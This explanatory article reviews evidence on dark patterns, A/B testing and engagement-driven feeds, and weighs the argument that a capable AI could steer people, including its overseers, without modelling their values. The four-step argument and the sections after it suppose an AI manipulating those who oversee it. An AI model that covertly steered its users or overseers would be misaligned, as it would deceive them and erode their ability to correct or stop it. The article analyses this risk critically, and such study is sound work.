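# Dark patterns and engagement-driven feeds as evidence that people can be steered without a model of their values

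## What is the argument from dark patterns and feeds?

A dark pattern is an interface design that confuses, obstructs or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. A recommender selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user, and its output on a social media app is the feed. Companies develop both largely by testing variants on live users, recording the reactions and keeping the variants that get more of the reaction they want. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this practice as evidence that an AI system could steer people while holding little information about what they value and giving that information no weight.

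In slides on the website of California's privacy regulator, the law professor Lior Strahilevitz (2022) described an experiment on dark patterns. The researchers told participants that they had signed them up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then billed monthly. Some participants saw a screen with "Accept and Continue (Recommended)" already ticked. The only alternative, "Other options", led to a second screen, where declining meant choosing "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". Together, the two screens raised acceptance compared with a control group.

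A company doesn't need psychology to choose such a design over a plain one. It can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one of two versions of a page, message or product and compares the results. If 80 of 1,000 visitors accept on the plain screen and 130 of 1,000 accept on the pre-ticked one (invented figures), the company keeps the pre-ticked screen. Some of the 130 wanted the plan, some missed the tick, some took "recommended" for disinterested advice, and some just wanted to get on with what they were doing. The company's decision uses only the two totals, so it doesn't need to know these reasons as long as all it wants is more acceptances.

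Steering here means changing what people do by choosing what they see for its effect on them. The company does this by using regularities in how people react, without a model of what they value or why. "Shallow steering" is a working label for this method, not an established term.

### Designs, feeds and quick judgement

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) credits Harry Brignull with coining the term "dark patterns" in 2010. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) notes that the term still has no commonly accepted definition. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a screen chosen by A/B test can fall under it even if nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) counts both overt and covert designs, so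 a design can be a dark pattern in its sense whether or not users could see how it worked on them.

Feeds rely on the same sort of evidence, but much more of it. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes recommenders as systems that tailor a set of items to each user based on past behaviour, user attributes and features of the items. Operators commonly set these systems to increase engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement can rise for reasons no user would welcome. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, cite an experiment that found "negative engagement", clicks that people made because they had trouble finding the information they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would make that information even harder to find.

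Both techniques rely on quick judgement. Psychologists often contrast fast, habitual judgement (System 1) with slow, reflective judgement (System 2), labels made popular by Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). People use the first when they leave a ticked box as it is and the second when they work out what a monthly fee will cost. The division is a simplification, because the brain does not contain two separate systems and most decisions mix both kinds of judgement. Habit often serves people well, but quick judgements go wrong in regular ways. *Regulating Dark Patterns* defines a consumer bias as a systematic, rather than random, departure from how a consumer ought to decide. In a designer's A/B test, random errors would tend to cancel out, but a systematic one can make a version win even if nobody can explain why.

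Slow judgement also matters in deliberate scrutiny, when someone with a reason to look for steering takes the time to check for it. That person might be a careful user, a researcher, a regulator or an AI developer. Steering is harder to hide from them than from people who are busy with something else. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It adds that many systems may already be covert because people understand so little of how they work. A feed can be covert in this sense for its users even if an auditor with the logs can see quite clearly how it works.

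### Three levels of knowledge

To steer people, a company or automated system needs to know, at a minimum, which version of a design gets more of them to do what it wants. An A/B test shows this for a group of users as a whole.

Knowing how a particular person will react takes a local model of reaction, which predicts one person's or group's next response to one option, such as the probability of a click. Given a user's record *x* and a set of candidate items, a simple click-maximising system estimates P(click | *x*, *a*) for each item *a* and shows the item with the highest estimate. Even if the record covers years of behaviour and the estimates are very good, they need not reflect whether the person was glad afterwards.

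Knowing what a person values and would object to is a different matter. A system represents a user's values if it contains information about what that person would endorse on reflection and that information affects what the system does. In a proposal for improving recommenders, Vendrov and Nixon similarly distinguish what users want to do in the moment from what they would want with more information and more time to deliberate. A survey answer that is stored but never affects the ranking would not count as a representation of values. The information need not be used for the user's benefit, since a system could use it to get around their objections.

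Revealed preference is what an observer takes a person's behaviour to show they want. The idea depends on something like the assumption that enough data on people's reactions amounts to knowledge of their values. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Netflix began with stated preferences, in the form of users' ratings, and moved to engagement and later retention because these served its business better, as Gorman and Armstrong recount. They think neither kind of preference is adequate. People often do not say what they really want, and irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented, such as a pre-ticked box, alter what they choose.

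The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, illustrates the difficulty with a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. Gorman and Armstrong formalise the point using R for what a person values, p for the way the person turns values into choices, mistakes included, and π for the resulting behaviour. R and p together determine π, but different pairs of R and p can produce the same π. The blunder, for example, fits both a wish to win combined with poor play and a wish to lose combined with perfect play. In terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, H(R, p) > H(π). Inferring values from behaviour therefore requires someone to supply extra assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Inferring behaviour is easier, because even partial knowledge of R or p reveals much of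 π.

Gorman and Armstrong also built a toy recommender to compare how useful these kinds of information are. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video concern what users enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five are tricks, such as cliffhangers. The probability of a full viewing is exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²), where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. With complete information on both, the system got a full viewing about 77% of the time. With no information, it started below 40% and improved as it observed which videos the user finished. A comparison system that always chose the video closest to the user's tastes got about 46%, but it was the only one that left users better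 off. Its users received a value of around +3, compared with −2.4 under the system with complete information, where 0 is the value of doing something else.

We can't infer anything about real feeds from these percentages, because the formula gives tastes and tricks equal weight by construction. The system that starts from nothing still learns what users enjoy, because its designers gave it the formula, with separate terms for tastes and weaknesses, and it estimates both from the viewing record. It uses what it learns only to get videos finished, so it is a model of learning values without serving them rather than a clean case of shallow steering. The argument from dark patterns and feeds is instead mostly about how far a system could steer people without learning their values at all.

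### The argument in four steps

An overseer is a person or institution that examines an AI system's behaviour and can correct or stop it.

1. Dark patterns, A/B-tested designs and engagement-driven feeds steer behaviour at scale.
2. They do so with knowledge of which version wins and how a person will react, and without knowledge of what the person values and would object to.
3. So steering people does not require knowing their values.
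4. So a capable AI could steer its overseers without learning, still less sharing, most of what they value.

Parts of this argument have been around for some time. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) argued that even a comparatively simple algorithm for curating a social feed could arrive at manipulative strategies, such as choosing content to exhaust the user, just by optimising its objective. It said that not every strategy would harm users, but that some would probably be too complicated for anyone to interpret, and so hard to predict or regulate. Russell came close to making the whole argument in his BBC Reith Lectures. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said that feed algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively.

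Russell has also made a stronger claim, that click-maximising systems gain by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage from his book *Human Compatible* and calls the claim bold and surprising. The four steps do not depend on this claim, because they require only changes in behaviour, which could happen without any change in preferences.

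The third step reasons that if some systems steer people without knowing their values, then steering does not inherently require that knowledge. One sound example would establish this, but only for the kind of behaviour in the example. Evidence that people leave a box ticked, for instance, does not show whether the same holds for a decision someone has thought about for a week. The fourth step extends the claim to a far more capable system, to people who are watching for problems, and to decisions about whether to trust, correct or shut down an AI.

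"Steer" can also refer to three different findings: that behaviour changed, that it changed against the person's values, and that the change escaped deliberate scrutiny. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms, where switching the default from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations because of inertia and the effort of departing from a default. This method is shallow, in that it needs no model of the person's values. But someone who favours donation and never got round to the form would presumably approve of the result, and anyone who reads the form can see the default. Russell warns that a machine might also gradually mould a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In that case, a claim that behaviour changed against the person's values would have to specify when they held those values.

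### Understanding people and caring about what they want

The argument matters because people disagree about whether an AI that understands what people want must come to care about it. One side holds that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what people mean, and would therefore act on it. The other replies that a system can understand what someone wants without wanting it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this distinction in a note to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He says the complexity of human values matters for what an AI must be made to want, and that he never meant it to show that a superintelligent machine would find those values hard to understand or predict.

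The argument from dark patterns and feeds casts doubt on an assumption both sides can share, that a dangerous AI would understand people well. The hopeful view has three steps: an AI needs influence over people to be dangerous, influence requires understanding what they value, and understanding brings caring with it, or at least makes caring easy to instil. Yudkowsky's distinction is an objection to the third step. If shallow steering extends to capable systems, the second step fails, because an AI could gain influence without that understanding. Someone who still believed that understanding brings caring would then have less reason for comfort.

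Current AI systems complicate this argument because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that they therefore have to learn very early what concepts such as helpfulness and honesty mean, though it grants that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it. There may be no real case of such a system steering people "without learning" what they value, and the fourth step would then have to rest on "sharing". A crux is whether the system's influence over people uses what it has learned about their values or could work without it.

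### Which evidence bears on which step

Randomised experiments on interfaces and feeds test the premise that these systems steer behaviour. Counts of the sites that use such designs, and of the people who see them, help show whether they do so "at scale".

The premise about what the systems know needs different evidence, such as what an A/B test records, what a ranking system computes, and what its operator has added. *What are you optimizing for?* describes recommenders that their operators modified to serve values such as diversity, well-being and factual accuracy. If such a change gives the ranking system information about what users would endorse, the premise does not fully hold for that system.

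Comparisons between what feeds deliver and what people say they want also bear on this premise, though less directly. If engagement tracks what users endorse, a local model of their reactions would implicitly contain information about their values. If engagement differs from what they endorse, that strengthens the case that people can be steered without such information, and that some of the steering goes against their values.

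Simulations and training experiments can test the inference to the third step on its own, because the experimenter controls what information a learner receives and can see whether it finds manipulative strategies from reactions alone. Studies of whether people notice and resist steering when they look for it, and direct tests on people who evaluate or supervise AI systems, bear on the fourth step. A click experiment on hurried shoppers bears on that step only to the extent that overseers at work resemble those shoppers, even if the effect is large.

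## How strongly do dark patterns change choices?

Brignull's term borrows from software design. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson explains in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) that a design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem, such as a checkbox or a navigation menu. An antipattern is a common solution that causes trouble later, whereas a dark pattern may work well for the company that uses it. Others noticed such designs too. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) includes a paper by Conti and Sobiesk, also from 2010, that came out before the term caught on. Brignull listed twelve types, which later researchers regrouped into seven and then five.

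Some of these designs make one option easier than another. Preselection, like the ticked box in the data protection experiment, catches people who leave things as they are. Obstruction makes the option the company dislikes slower or harder to reach. A subscription may take one click to start and several pages or a phone call to cancel, so customers who find cancelling tedious put it off and pay for another month. Hidden information makes a price or condition harder to notice in time. The company puts it in small print, behind a link or at the last step of a purchase, when buyers have already spent time on the order and would have to start again elsewhere.

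Trick questions use double negatives or misleading labels so that people who read quickly choose the opposite of what they intend. Confirmshaming words the refusal to make it feel like an admission, as in "No thanks, I don't want to save money". Nagging repeats a request after the user dismisses it. Some users give in, and others conclude that the request is compulsory. Dickinson's example is an Instagram prompt about notifications that offered "Not Now" and "OK" but no "Never". False urgency, such as an untrue low-stock warning or a countdown to a fake deadline, pushes people to decide before they have compared alternatives.

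### How common they are

Arunesh Mathur and colleagues ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping sites for *Dark Patterns at Scale* and found 1,818 dark patterns. The patterns appeared on 11.1% of the sites and were more common on popular ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022). Dickinson adds that 183 sites used deceptive practices, and that on 140 sites the offer stayed open after a countdown timer ran out. The team also found 22 outside suppliers that offered dark patterns as ready-made products, so a shop could install one without designing or testing anything.

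Later counts are far higher. In 2020 Di Geronimo and colleagues found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. UOC's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union* cites a 2022 report that found them in 97% of the websites and apps most popular with European consumers. The studies looked at different products and used different definitions, so these figures do not show a ninefold rise. Dickinson points out that Di Geronimo's team counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user, which covers much more than deception.

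A newer count covers only cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to let a site collect their data. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and used a computer vision model to measure how strongly each button draws the eye. Of the banners that complied with European data protection law, 38% still steered attention towards the accept button. Earlier studies' methods, which looked only for a highlighted button, would have caught 27%.

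### An unwanted subscription

A company might use a design because it works, or because its competitors use it. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how much difference dark patterns make, using the data protection experiment that opened the previous section and a larger follow-up. They describe their results as the first public evidence of the power of these designs.

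The first study sampled 1,963 American adults, weighted to match the census. Participants first spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then told everyone, whatever their answers, that an algorithm had found them to be especially concerned about privacy and that they were now enrolled in the plan. The control group had a plain choice. The mild version used the two screens with the ticked box and the shaming refusal. The aggressive version added up to three more screens, with ten-second countdowns, for people who still refused. One last prompt followed, on which "Yes" confirmed the refusal and the researchers counted "No, cancel" as acceptance.

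| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | – | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild version raised acceptance from 11.3% to 25.8%, an increase of 14.5 percentage points, or 128%. Luguri and Strahilevitz call this a "228 percent increase", but 2.28 is the ratio of the two rates. Much of the increase came early, with 20.7% accepting on the first altered screen. That screen combined a ticked box, a "recommended" label and no button clearly labelled as a refusal, so we can't tell from this figure which of the three mattered most.

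Only the aggressive version provoked a backlash, and the bad moods came entirely from people who declined the plan. Those who accepted felt no worse than the control group. A company that adopted the mild version would more than double its sign-ups while losing little goodwill, which is why Strahilevitz calls the mild patterns the most insidious. People may have noticed the design and not minded it, so the lack of anger doesn't show that they missed it.

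In the follow-up study, raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no statistically significant difference to acceptance, which was 19.8% at the lower price and 17.3% at the higher one (p = 0.09). Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns affect choices far more than price does. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*: participants may not have believed that they would really have to pay. The follow-up plan came with a free month, and 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Many of them would probably have forgotten, but people who expect to cancel have little reason to care about the price.

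### Which patterns worked

The follow-up, with 3,777 participants, was designed to measure the effect of each pattern separately. Each participant saw one of five wordings of the offer and one of four layouts for the answer, some of them neutral. Hidden information and obstruction were among the most effective patterns. In the hidden information version, the offer promised a free month and gave the price after that only in small grey print at the bottom of the page.

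After participants had made their choice, the researchers also asked half of them a trick question, whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. Of those asked, 33.4% said yes, which counted as accepting. But when the researchers asked the people who said yes whether they had accepted the plan, only half of them (16.7% of everyone who got the trick question) said they had. The other half had accepted without realising it, which is stronger evidence than a higher acceptance rate.

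False urgency did not raise acceptance of the data protection plan when a message announced that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. The message put participants in a better mood than the control wording did. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that scarcity messages had a small effect, but on people's stated urge to buy rather than on actual purchases. Online survey workers saw a food supplement and rated their urge to buy it from one to seven. The average was 3.78 in the control group, 4.22 with a warning of low stock and 4.31 with a claim of high demand. Differences between the groups accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers.

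### Who is susceptible

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns. In the first study, after they controlled for income and other characteristics, this held for the mild version but not the aggressive one. In the follow-up, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% in the control condition to 17.8% among people with at most a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a university degree. The designs changed the less educated group's behaviour more, although it was still the group least likely to accept.

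Zac and colleagues expected the same result but mostly didn't find it. In their experiment with 2,252 participants in the United Kingdom, people in every group were susceptible, and there was only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. Schilling and Sergeeva (2026), in *Dark Patterns to Nudge Them All?*, write that little is known about what makes some people more vulnerable than others. Who is more vulnerable may not matter much to a company, since it can show everyone a design that works on most people.

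### Choices with money at stake

Survey participants are in some ways easy to steer, because they want to finish, may trust a university, and lose nothing by clicking "accept". Zac and colleagues tried to make accepting feel like spending real money. They asked people to review the website of BeanStocks, an invented investment product, and then offered them the chance to buy it. Depending on the group, the offer was neutral, showed the "reject" button in faint grey, made refusing harder, or worded the refusal to shame people. Anyone who accepted went to a payment page and had to choose an amount of at least £10 or cancel. Before anyone entered full card details, the researchers revealed that the product wasn't real.

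The dark patterns affected whether people accepted the offer, but the effect shrank once the payment page appeared. Experiments that stop at the first click therefore probably overstate how many people would pay. But if a company already has the customer's card details, the first click may be all it needs.

A change in sales doesn't show whether people ended up with something they did not want. To measure this, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, in *The transaction test* (2026), first asked participants how much data protection was worth to them in euros. They then offered each participant two entertainment packages that were equivalent except that the cheaper one included the sale of the participant's data. The researchers set the extra price of the package with data protection €2.50 below the value the participant had given, so choosing the cheaper package was always inconsistent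 with that value. Participants earned €5 for a consistent choice and 50 cents for an inconsistent one. A design fails the test if it produces more inconsistent choices than a plain design does.

The experiment had 7,430 participants in six European countries. Among those who received a small payment for explaining their choice, 37.8% made inconsistent choices when shown the plain design, compared with 47.3% when shown a dark pattern. Hiding the line about data behind three clickable dots raised the rate by 12.3 percentage points over the plain design, and an emotional sales message raised it by 6.0. Adding a picture to that message, matched to the participant's gender and to whether they were introverted or extroverted, brought the increase to 9.8 points. The extra 3.8 points were not statistically significant, so personalisation brought no clear gain, though the estimate is too imprecise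 to rule out a modest one.

The high rate of error with the plain design calls for some caution. One package showed its price for three months and the other for twelve, so some people probably got the arithmetic wrong. Errors were more common when participants lost money for every second they took, with 45.5% choosing inconsistently with the plain design and 50.9% with a dark pattern. The patterns raised the rate less in this group, perhaps because many of the people they would have steered were already choosing badly. But the patterns also worked on participants who had to explain their decision, who spent an average of 144 seconds on it, compared with 24 for those in a hurry. A final screen that summarised the choice and let people change it made no detectable difference. None of the participants had been warned to look for steering, so these results don't show whether a warning would help.

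Because people's stated valuations may be unreliable, Bogliacino and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them the value of the package they chose minus its price. Inconsistent choices rose from 36% with the plain design to 79% when the design hid the information about data. The researchers also tested two versions of an interface with emotional wording and a coloured button. The version that promoted the cheaper package raised inconsistency by 18 percentage points, and the version that promoted the other package lowered it by 15. The same technique steered people towards or away from their interests, depending on which package it promoted.

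Not every visual trick works. In *Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier version of the paper, people chose between lotteries, and merely highlighting one of them did not reproduce the effect of an emotional message. The same paper cites field experiments with real customers, two of which found that drip pricing, in which a seller reveals fees one at a time during the purchase, had large effects on what people bought. Those experiments answer the objection about hypothetical stakes, but they did not measure whether buyers regretted the purchase.

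### Cookie banners and habit

Midas Nouwens and colleagues, whose results Sin and colleagues summarise, compared several designs of cookie banner. Leaving a "reject all" button off the banner's first page, which made refusing harder, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. It made no difference whether the banner blocked the website until the visitor answered or appeared alongside the content.

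Grossman and colleagues have doubts about experiments of this kind. According to a survey they cite, many have small samples, and years of banners without a real choice have trained people to click "accept". Participants may also share data with researchers that they would withhold from a company. An experiment also tests only the designs that the researchers thought of. Utz and colleagues, for example, tested a highlighted button only in blue.

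The habit of clicking "accept" makes the raw consent rate a poor guide to what people want, though habit alone cannot explain why they consent more often to one banner than to another. An effect measured on people with this habit also may not carry over to a choice they have never seen before. But the habit is another regularity a company can use to collect consent, without knowing whether a visitor considered the question or stopped reading banners years ago.

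### What the designer had to know

None of the main patterns requires a profile of the individual user. Each of them does rest on some knowledge of people in general.

| Pattern | What the designer had to know |
|---|---|
| Preselection | Many people leave a setting as it is |
| Obstruction | Which option users will want to reach, and that some give up if it takes longer |
| Trick question | How people misread a sentence when they are in a hurry |
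| Hidden information | Which fact would put buyers off |
| Confirmshaming | What users would be embarrassed to say about themselves |
| Nagging | People give in to repeated requests or take them for requirements |
| False urgency | People dislike missing out on this kind of offer |

Some of this is knowledge about what people value. Clicking "I don't care about protecting my data" is uncomfortable only for someone who thinks they ought to care. A company that hides a price or a data-sharing clause has usually guessed that customers would object to it. This knowledge is crude and applies to shoppers as a group, and the website's code doesn't contain it, but the designer still used it to design the site.

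These experiments are therefore good evidence that people can be steered without a model of the individual, but weaker evidence that they can be steered without any knowledge of human values. The patterns' designers and the researchers who adapted them already knew what it is like to be hurried, embarrassed or put off by a price, and they used that knowledge to choose which screens to try. An automated system without that knowledge would have to get its candidate designs elsewhere, or try enough of them to find the effective ones by chance.

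## What can A/B testing achieve without understanding the user?

An A/B test works the same way whether a psychologist or a random number generator came up with the designs.

### How a test works

Visitors differ in age, mood, income and reasons for being there, but in a large sample random assignment spreads these differences about evenly across the two versions, so the company can ignore them. The software compares the two groups' average reactions, such as the share who clicked. If the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, the company keeps the version that scored higher and tests the next idea against it.

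The number of visitors this takes depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. If a fraction p of visitors click, the difference between two groups of n people has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, because some samples will be unlucky. Solving for n gives a rule of thumb found in *Power Analysis is Essential* by Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026):

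n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Suppose that 10% of visitors click and the company wants to detect a rise to 10.5%. It needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.005² = 57,600 people per version. Ten wins in a row, each raising the rate by 5% of its current value, would bring it to 10% × 1.05¹⁰, or about 16.3%. If every idea worked and every test detected the improvement, the ten tests would take fewer than 1.2 million visitors in total.

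A bandit algorithm shifts traffic toward the designs that get more clicks while the results are still coming in. In a common type called Thompson sampling, the software keeps a range of plausible click rates for each design. For each new visitor, it draws a random number from every range and shows the design with the highest draw. At first the ranges overlap, so every design gets a share of the traffic. As evidence builds up, weak designs rarely draw the highest number, so fewer people see them. Nobody has to decide when to stop the test. The software needs only a count of views and clicks for each design.

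### Why real gains are smaller

Gains of 5% are rare. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have worked on large-scale testing at big companies, put the typical gain below 1%. They report that 250 tests of Airbnb's search ranking over a year and a half raised conversion (the share of visitors who book) by 6% in total. The average successful test added 0.3%, which implies only about 20 successes. By the rule above, detecting a 0.3% gain on a click rate of 10% would take 16 million people per version, so only a very large company can improve through gains this small.

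Some published gains are much larger, partly because of the "winner's curse". One definition in *Valuing Winners* (2026) is the gap between the estimated effect of the version a company selects and its true effect. Versions with lucky results are more likely to win, so winners look better than they are. If the true rise in the example with 57,600 people per version were 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.5, the test would find a significant rise only about 29% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 0.46 points, nearly double the true rise.

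Some changes that win A/B tests are not improvements. If one idea in ten works, about 22% of the statistically significant gains from well-run tests are false, according to a formula in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022). The share is much higher for small tests. The paper discusses a published gain of 337% from a test with 157 visitors, in which 3 of 82 converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had been involved in tens of thousands of tests and had never seen a change close to that size.

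Gains reported from an A/B test can shrink when someone repeats the test at scale. A marketing study based on 919 visits reported 55% more clicks after a change from square to rounded buttons. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about two to three million users each and found gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports their eight replications of four popular design changes. Every effect was much smaller than earlier claims, only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

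Gains can also shrink after a launch. Regular users may click on a design because it is new and stop once they are used to it. If a bigger button and a shorter form both win over the same hesitant visitors, a company that adopts both changes will gain less than the sum of the two test results.

How far testing can move people depends a great deal on which designs people choose to test. These tiny gains come from website tests, which typically compare two ordinary designs. The experiment in which dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a data protection plan compared a plain choice with screens that people had built to make refusal difficult.

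### Small effects on many people

An effect too small to matter to any one person can still produce a large total. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message at the top of their feeds. The message encouraged them to vote, linked to polling place information, offered an "I Voted" button and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users got the message without the faces, and about 613,000 got no message.

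In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to compare the groups. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect.

An increase of 0.39 percentage points is about one extra vote per 256 users. Across 60 million users, that would be about 234,000 votes. Counting only users they could match to voting records, Bond and colleagues estimated about 60,000 extra votes, plus 280,000 among close friends of people who had seen the message. The direct effect has a wide margin of error, roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points, so the true total could be several times smaller or nearly twice as large. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues,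 2017) reports another significant increase in voting when Facebook repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election.

The message changed what people did, but in plain view, and most of the extra voters presumably didn't mind having voted. The researchers also had good reason to try showing friends' faces, because earlier studies had found that social pressure raises turnout.

In another Facebook experiment, users could not see what the company had changed. For one week in January 2012, the software left some posts containing positive words out of some users' feeds, and some posts containing negative words out of others'. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) analysed what the 689,003 users then wrote. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand,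 and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. The standardised effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, on a scale where psychologists call 0.2 small.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread between users without their awareness. But word counts are a weak measure of mood, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may simply hold back good news. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, which probably matters more to a company that wants people to post. The users didn't know about the experiment, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

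Governments test messages too. A nudge changes how an organisation presents a choice without removing any options, for example by rewording a letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 trials, with 23 million participants, to nudges published in academic journals. The 126 include every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for public agencies.

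The average nudge in academic journals raised take-up of what it promoted by 8.7 percentage points (33.4%), compared with 1.4 points (8.0%) in trials run by nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to journals' preference for striking results, a bias made worse by small samples. An 8% gain is still large compared with typical gains from website tests, perhaps because few people had tried to improve the letters being tested.

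Public agencies often don't adopt the version that wins a trial. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in US city departments and found that after only 27% of the trials did the departments use the tested nudge in later communications. A website's software can switch every visitor to the winning version within minutes, so a company can test and adopt new versions far more often.

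### Who writes the versions

Upworthy, a US media company, tested headlines and images for every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released the records of 32,487 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. The tests covered 150,817 "packages", each a headline with an image and sometimes a short text. The software assigned a package to a viewer 538 million times.

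People did most of the creative work before a test began. Writers searched for stories they found "awesome, meaningful, and visual" and created several packages for each one. The tests had no control group and included only the packages the writers expected to do best. Editors watched the clicks, decided when to stop, and sometimes published a package other than the top performer.

Most of the tests were too small to identify anything but a very clear winner. On average, about 3,570 viewers saw each package, and 1.5% of them clicked. By the rule of thumb for sample size, a comparison of two such packages can reliably detect only a rise to about 2.3% or more, a gain of more than half. Editors who stopped a test when the numbers looked good would have picked even more false winners. In a later *Author Correction* (2024), Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that 7,004 of the tests, or 22%,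 may not have randomised viewers properly, probably because a cache on the website kept serving the same package for a while.

Upworthy was still a huge success, and for a time people shared its articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. Its writers must deserve much of the credit. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes how, early on, the company replaced a video caption that named the speaker and his topic with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views. Counting clicks could show that the second caption did better, but someone who knew what makes people curious had to write it.

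Blind trial and error almost certainly would not have produced that caption. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, almost all gibberish, and Upworthy tested about 150,000 packages in more than two years. Testing works when someone has already narrowed the candidates to a handful that might succeed.

But people who write good options often can't tell which one is best. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US political campaigns tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. They had the testing company Swayable's complete archive, so campaigns could not hide their failures. A summary of the same title by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes their conclusion that it is "difficult to predict ex ante which ads persuade". Experiments helped campaigns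 choose, but the benefit went mostly to rich ones, since a slightly better advertisement is worth much more to a campaign that can show it to millions of people. Testing has since become routine, at least by Swayable's account. The company reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests in 2025 for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

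### Does it help to know the person?

A company running an ordinary A/B test picks one winning version for everybody. If it knew more about each person, it might do better by matching the message to them. Matz and colleagues tried this in a 2017 study of Facebook advertisements. They wrote versions to suit different personality traits, inferred people's traits from their Facebook likes, and reported that matched advertisements drew more clicks and purchases than mismatched ones.

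Critics, including Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, replied that Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to people who are likely to respond to it, not to a random sample, so the people who saw matched advertisements may already have differed from the others. Kohavi and colleagues don't accept comparisons on advertising platforms as experiments for the same reason. In the study of rounded shapes, two Google advertisements that should have split the traffic evenly received 65,495 and 83,331 views, which would almost never happen with random assignment. Bogliacino and colleagues did randomise their test of dark patterns, and they found no clear gain from matching a picture to the participant's personality.

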